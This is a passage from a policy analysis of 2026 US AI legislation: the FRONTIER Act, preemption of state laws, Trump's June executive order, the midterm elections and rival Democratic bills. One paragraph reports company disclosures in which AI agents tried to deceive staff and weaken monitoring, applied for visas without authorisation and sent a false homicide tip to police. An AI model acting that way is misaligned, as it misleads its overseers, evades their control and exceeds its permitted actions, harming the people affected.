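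The statement also had less authority than its tone suggested. Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren co-chair the commission because of their committee posts, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025), but neither was among the three who issued the statement. On 9 June Lieu, also vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, said the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and not for the party's leaders or the caucus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He agreed with Trahan that regulating AI was urgent, but said in Congress "you have to build a consensus". He said the commission would have its own framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries by the end of the year.

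### Unions, civil liberties groups and safety groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed preempting state laws, according to Roll Call.

The draft offered unions mostly information. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so in the 60-day notice that federal law already requires and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. The Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and study how to help displaced workers. These measures would not prevent layoffs or compensate workers who lost their jobs. A union could welcome the notices and still think they were not worth the loss of state powers, even though states could continue to regulate how employers use AI.

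The draft leaves civil rights laws in force, including their bans on discrimination, but civil liberties groups such as the ACLU could lose the chance to win state laws that address bias earlier, such as a requirement to audit training data before a model reaches employers or landlords. The draft has no federal rule on that subject.

Brad Carson of ARI gave the fullest objection. He called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor of state AI law into "a federal ceiling", and said state lawmakers had served as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. The word "ceiling" is accurate for frontier safety during the three years of preemption but wrong for AI use, which states could still regulate as strictly as they liked. ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before the draft came out, so it was opposing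 preemption in general before it could weigh the draft's terms.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Most of those state laws concern deployed products and would survive, so they are weak examples of what the draft would preempt. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* is less accurate still, because it says the bill would "preempt states from regulating AI" without mentioning that the preemption is limited to AI development.

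In July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the complaint more precisely. His *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. On that view, the safety rules were worth having, but Trahan had conceded too much to get them, and narrowing one clause could fix the problem.

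### Republican leaders and the White House

The draft had little support from Republican leaders either. Steve Scalise said that for AI legislation he would look to Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, and not to Obernolte. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Obernolte and Trahan sit on that committee but neither has a leadership role. Scalise supported preempting "bad local policies" but did not say which ones or for how long. Hooper Lundy reported that other House Republicans feared the draft could inhibit innovation.

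Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. This was the clearest sign of the White House's view, though a general one. Compulsory audits every six months would seem to be such a strict requirement. Trump had just signed an order asking developers to submit their models for review voluntarily.

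Trahan had therefore made concessions to a Republican who could not win his own party's support. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported a common view that the draft was unlikely to leave committee. This gave other Democrats a practical reason to hold back, since endorsing preemption would have lost them support among unions and safety groups without producing a law.

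### Sanders's public stake

That same week, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with Senate Democrats, announced plans for a much more far-reaching bill. It would give the federal government a 50 percent stake in major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like those of Norway and Alaska. He argued that the public had earned its share because companies had built AI from people's books, art and social media posts.

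The stake would give the government voting shares and half the seats on each company's board, so it could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. Sanders suggested that the president could nominate the board members and the Senate confirm them. As the companies grew, the fund could pay dividends to Americans or help finance Medicare and education. Alaska's fund pays each resident about $1,000 a year from oil and mining revenue.

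Trump showed some interest, telling reporters on 5 June that he would meet AI companies to discuss government stakes and that "pieces could be given to the American public". But he was describing a share of the wealth and did not endorse giving public representatives a veto. Sanders's design would also give much of that veto to whoever was president, then Trump. And a government that relied on AI dividends to pay for Medicare would have a reason to be lenient with the companies it owned.

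The plan did not settle whether states should keep their AI laws, the question that divided Trahan from the commission. Public directors could restrain a company either way, and Sanders separately backed Edward Markey's bill to defend the state laws. But his proposal raised the standard by which progressives might judge any compromise, because a twice-yearly audit looks modest compared with half ownership of OpenAI.

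### How much preemption, and for what

Democrats disagreed over whether to accept even temporary preemption and over what Congress should give in return. Trahan would accept three years without state laws on AI development in exchange for federal audits, whistleblower protections and a role for state attorneys general. Peters and Subramanyam were willing to negotiate from those terms. The commission's leaders rejected them but did not reject preemption itself, and at least Gottheimer had said he could accept it in a strong enough law. Markey had named no terms, and Carson's argument about ceilings would apply to almost any law that stopped states from going further.

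Don Beyer's position fell in between. He wanted states to keep their powers until federal protections were working, but the draft would have preempted state laws up to a year before the first audits, which were due a year after enactment. Obernolte and Trahan could have partly addressed his concern by delaying preemption until the audits began.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced part of the draft as a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It covers frontier safety but leaves out the draft's provisions on workers. Peters said the consultation had "worked", while Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could pass and get Trump's signature, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER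 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The sponsors narrowed the preemption considerably. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It expressly exempts state laws that protect minors from AI. California's laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive too, since neither is about catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would still be the main targets, though a state could argue that its existing obligations are not "new".

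But the bill makes the preemption permanent, dropping the draft's three-year limit, which Trahan had defended as a way to keep Congress engaged. Democrats who had refused a broader, temporary ban now had to consider this one.

The bill also changed the June draft's audit rules. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed organization to judge whether those frameworks were adequate. A developer earning $600 million a year would have faced that deeper review under the draft but not under the bill. The reviewers would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass despite a serious danger if its benefits seemed large enough.

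In exchange, the bill would give the Commerce Secretary a power that no state has, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also bar the president and other officials from using any other law to restrict a model on those grounds, unless that law expressly allowed it. That would protect companies from improvised federal orders but leave the decision with a secretary the president can fire.

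Some groups found the new version better. The Alliance for a Better Future, the child safety group, called it "a serious step forward" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Carson said in an ARI statement that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns. He still objected that the preemption would start immediately while the market for auditors would take years to build, that courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers, and that it had no end date. The bill's text supports his point about timing, since developers would have a year to publish their frameworks but the preemption section provides no matching delay.

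The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Like the GUARDRAILS Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends.

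## The June executive order, the midterms and the Democrats' own plans

While members of Congress argued over the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Trump acted on the most capable AI models on his own authority. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is mainly about cybersecurity. It called for a "framework" for how AI companies share new models with the government before release. This is separate from the March framework, in which the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the December order had also targeted.

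### A voluntary review

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the review works. Security agencies design classified tests of a model's cyberattack and cyberdefense abilities. A model that does well enough counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves undefined. Its developer can then give the government 30 days to examine the model before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies had until 1 August to define the term and write the framework.

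Developers can decline to take part in the review. The final text rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review would miss risks if major developers stayed away, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if 30 days was too short. The order provided no new money.

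The White House recommended in March that agencies have a way to study the most capable models, and the June order gives them one without waiting for Congress. The order still lacks the binding duties on developers that Democrats had found missing in March.

*Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, was the mildest Democratic response. Warner, one of the few Senate Democrats open to a deal on preemption, called the order a "course correction" and said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Some of the order's tasks do resemble those in President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts was harsher in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She called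 the review "entirely optional" and said companies could ignore the administration whenever the process became inconvenient.

The lobbying firm BGR, by contrast, called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), though it expected some people to object to the 30 days.

In practice, the administration did not always leave the choice to companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. On 4 August, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Senate Democrats wrote to the administration about what they considered haphazard responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked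 what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous to release and which laws let them restrict it (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply.

These questions arose from the order's design. If the review is voluntary, the government needs another legal power to stop a company that fails it, and the order creates none.

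The 1 August deadline passed without a public framework. In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to release the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a document shared only with the largest companies would put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Supporters of preemption often say that state laws favor big companies over startups. Their opponents made the same complaint about a federal policy, with some justification, since a startup cannot prepare for rules it has not seen.

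### What Warren and Blumenthal asked

On 5 October Warren and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials to ask whether technology companies had shaped the June order and its framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold 2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. In a release reposted by Targeted News Service, Warren accused the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs". Clarke had made a similar charge in March, but about a different document and with less evidence.

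A detailed account of the letter is in an article by 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The senators described two retreats, both based on press reports:

- In May the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited set of users. The government could have blocked a model it considered unacceptably risky. After executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the administration made the review voluntary and covered fewer models.
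- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly raised concerns with Trump, and the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

Other sources support the second part. The law firm Taft confirms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May and that the final order cut the period from 90 days to 30. BGR repeats the report that Trump rejected the May version after David Sacks raised concerns. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote in a piece published by his office that "when powerful billionaires got him on the phone, he backed down."

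The sequence of drafts and objections is stronger evidence of industry influence than anything known about the March framework, where the main evidence was that the text resembled what companies had requested. It still does not show that the companies' arguments were wrong. According to Taft, the worry in May was that the order could hinder American competitiveness, and an official could have held that view without a call from Zuckerberg. Anthropic also complicates the case for industry influence, because it was among the objectors but was funding some of the opposition to the March framework.

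Warren and Blumenthal asked for records of meetings and messages with companies, earlier drafts of the order, and both the questions and answers from a 31-question survey that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or academics, what the government's tests measured, and what would happen if a model failed. They set a deadline of 19 October, but there seems to have been no public reply.

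The senators also objected to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Citing press reports, they said that Zuckerberg had been central to creating it and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had helped recruit other companies. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the senators did not accept it as a substitute for regulation.

By then the voluntary approach was the administration's settled policy. In late September Trump held a briefing with Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson after a meeting at the White House. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities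 within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The assessment would be due around the end of January, when Democrats will control Congress.

The FTC meanwhile subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation is an example of the White House's preference for existing agencies. Such an investigation can lead to penalties for a company that misled customers about safety, but it is less suited to requiring a test before release.

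The companies' own disclosures that month helped the case for binding rules. Lau and colleagues list several. OpenAI reported that agents working on its internal code had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. Only the most dangerous conduct of this kind would count as a reportable incident under SB 53.

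### The states after June

Six months after the December order, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans had written some of them, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The bills tended to be narrower than earlier ones. Lawmakers had pulled back from holding developers responsible for biased systems, partly because governors had vetoed or derailed such bills, and had turned to subjects such as chatbots for children and employers' use of AI.

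Illinois went further than any other state in regulating frontier developers. SB 315 requires them to have protocols for preventing catastrophes, as California and New York do, and adds annual independent audits. Asked about Trump's threats, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Nearly all Republican legislators voted for the bill too. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and the audits will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

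Auditors under the Illinois law will check only whether a company follows its own policies, whereas those in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have judged whether the policies were good enough. But Illinois has enacted its audit requirement, while Congress has not enacted one. The Illinois vote also suggests that some Republican officials want such laws, though one state's Republicans may not represent the party.

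### A year of threats against state laws

The December order had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. By mid-June, the Associated Press found, the White House had given no indication that it had sued over a state AI law or withheld any funds. That finding omits Colorado, where the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's AI law (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado legislators replaced the law before any court ruled on it. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", so the administration got some of what it wanted without winning in court.

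On 1 July the FTC opened another route to overriding state AI laws when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy, a subject Trump had assigned to the agency in the December order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports the statement's central claim that federal law implicitly overrides measures such as Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had by then rewritten its act, but the theory could apply to other states' laws on algorithmic discrimination.

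EPIC has opposed each of these moves. Four days after Trump signed the December order, its executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no power to cancel state laws or forbid states to regulate AI. In comments on the policy statement in July, the group said the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law."

Butler was right about the president, but the claim about agencies needs qualifying. Courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute even when Congress never mentioned preemption, and the commissioners were relying on that possibility. Their statement would not bind a judge, but a judge could agree with its reasoning and strike down a state law for conflicting with the statute that the FTC enforces.

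For that to happen, a court would probably have to accept that measures against discrimination make an AI system deceptive. A lender that corrects its software to stop it rejecting qualified Black applicants is not obviously deceiving anyone. The argument would be stronger against a state law that ordered a chatbot to give false answers, but Colorado never passed one.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still unclear whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. It noted that for a year the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a law passed by Congress.

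### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1932. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party could end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members.

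It is hard to say how much AI contributed. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. But in NBC's exit poll, cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The results are compatible because the Times/Siena pollsters let people name any issue and counted only one, while NBC's pollsters asked about AI directly. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could still say that data centers mattered. Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

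Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centers, deciding 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states against the industry, by Gage's count. These votes bear only indirectly on preemption, since the White House had wanted to leave zoning to the states. But they suggest that Bernie Sanders's campaign against data centers had more support among voters than in Congress, where only a handful of members had joined it.

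Campaign groups on both sides had treated the election as a test. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the AI-focused super PACs into factions and reports how much they had spent on races by 6 November.

| Side | Spending | Main backers or groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | $27.9 million | Leading the Future, funded by a16z's founders and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Did poorly, according to Hashim |
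| AI safety and populist groups | $44.4 million | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, among others | All 11 candidates targeted by these two groups lost |

The industry's critics outspent it on this measure, which is surprising given how much technology companies had put into super PACs by the spring. The table counts only what AI-focused groups spent on races, so it leaves out money that companies gave to other political groups and money the PACs had not spent. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, nearly three times the industry side's total between them.

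The record of 11 wins out of 11 is difficult to separate from a Democratic landslide. Industry-backed groups had argued before the election that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. They had an interest in saying so, but the warning was reasonable. The results do show that opposing AI regulation did not give candidates much protection in a bad year. Members of Congress deciding how to vote in 2027 may care more about that than about the exact effect of an advertisement.

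Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) attributes the fall to investors' fears that Democrats would slow data center construction.

### Rival Democratic bills

Democrats had started publishing their own proposals about a month before the election. They were preparing to govern, but according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), some also had the more immediate worry that Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the end of the old Congress on 3 January to push through a bill of their choice.

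One candidate was a bill that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was reportedly working on with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but they were far from a deal. The other was the FRONTIER Act, which Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed in October. His support was new, as Republican leaders had given the Obernolte–Trahan draft little backing in June. Many Democrats considered the bill unacceptable because of its preemption, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them.

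A late attempt could also have used the year-end defense bill, as in 2025. It would again have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expected to take over in January had even less reason to give way than the year before. Hashim and Irwin did not expect any of the AI bills to pass in 2026.

The Democratic proposals differ considerably. At a conference in early October, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, the main House sponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act, described a bill that would create a federal agency to set AI standards and give the government an "emergency switch" to shut down models. The bill directly contradicts the March framework, in which the White House asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body. It also addresses the complaint that Beyer's earlier bill offered no federal protections. Both said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption.

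Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline calling for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. She had said in the spring that she wanted "a federal standard that works", but the outline did not mention preemption, which let her leave open whether states could exceed that standard. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, replied that there would be no effective national framework "unless she is willing to get serious about preemption". He was probably right that Republicans would require this for a deal, but Cantwell had little reason to state her own terms a month before an election her party was likely to win.

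Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a "New Deal-style public service jobs program" for people who lose work to AI. The White House and Trahan had offered nothing comparable and relied mostly on training and information. Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas went furthest, with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban would make the argument over state disclosure rules seem minor, but the bill has much less chance of becoming law.

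The House Democratic commission was not on this list. In June, Ted Lieu had said the commission would give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. By October, members who had been told to wait for the commission's plan were already publishing their own.

Anthropic also sent a draft bill to a few congressional offices in October, and Politico obtained a copy. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill would have required outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to examine the most capable models and report any imminent risk within three days. The department could have asked a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The bill would also have preempted some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic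 had endorsed.

Angry safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without going to court first. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. The episode weakened any hope among Democrats that Anthropic, the most safety-minded company, would side with the states. Anthropic had disagreed with other companies about how strict federal rules should be, but like them it wanted those rules to replace some state laws.

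### Preserving stronger state laws

Progressive groups had set out their own terms before the election. On 16 September Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Consumer Reports and others wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

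The September letter outlines a federal law the groups would accept, which makes it more useful to a negotiator than much of what they had said in March. Weissman had called the framework hollow and Carson had called preemption a generational mistake, but neither had described a federal law he would accept.

On 19 November, about two weeks after the election, Trahan moved toward that position. In a section-by-section outline for a revised bill, she called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Illinois, for instance, could keep its annual audits unless the federal audits were stricter.

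Trahan's position had changed considerably in six months. In June she accepted a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, and in July a narrower ban with no end date. She made those concessions to a Republican House majority. By November she could expect her own party to soon decide which bills came to a vote, and a federal standard that states could not exceed would have lost her many Democratic votes.

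Floor preemption would meet the main Democratic objection, but it would give companies much less. Developers would still have to follow California, New York and Illinois rules wherever those were stricter, so the patchwork that Republicans and the industry wanted to end would remain. Obernolte had bargained for an area that only the federal government could regulate, and he would have to give up most of it.

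Broadband Breakfast raised the practical question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Deadlines are easy to compare, but a state might require faster reports on fewer kinds of incident, or have looser audit rules and larger fines. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and companies would have a reason to sue in every doubtful case. Congress could reduce the problem by naming the state laws it means to keep, or by requiring a separate comparison for each duty.

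### What the new majority can pass

Republicans could not pass preemption in 2025 or 2026 without at least seven Democratic votes. If Democrats have 56 senators in January, which Hashim thought possible, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes on an ordinary bill, and then Trump's signature.

If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted. Even on Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Repealing the December order would probably be hardest, since no Republican had sponsored either Markey's bill or the GUARDRAILS Act.

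*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the threat of a veto as a reason for Democrats to settle for light regulation. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a bill that creates a new agency, but less so for safety measures in general, because Republicans' views were shifting. Guthrie said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", and the administration had itself forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Trump might find it hard to veto a narrow bill on dangerous models after another serious incident.

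Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a bill Trump wants, as Republicans tried to do with the defense bill. A president cannot veto one clause of a bill and sign the rest. But some Democrats might be unwilling to hold up government funding over AI. Irwin and colleagues also expected the pressure to produce results before 2028 to divide the party's new members, because very different kinds of Democrats had won.

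The president cannot veto congressional investigations. Casar said before the election that Democrats would bring AI executives before Congress if they won the House, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected hearings and subpoenas. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and in line to chair it. As chair, she could seek a subpoena for the drafts of the June order and the companies' answers to the 31 questions, which in October she could only ask Bessent to provide.
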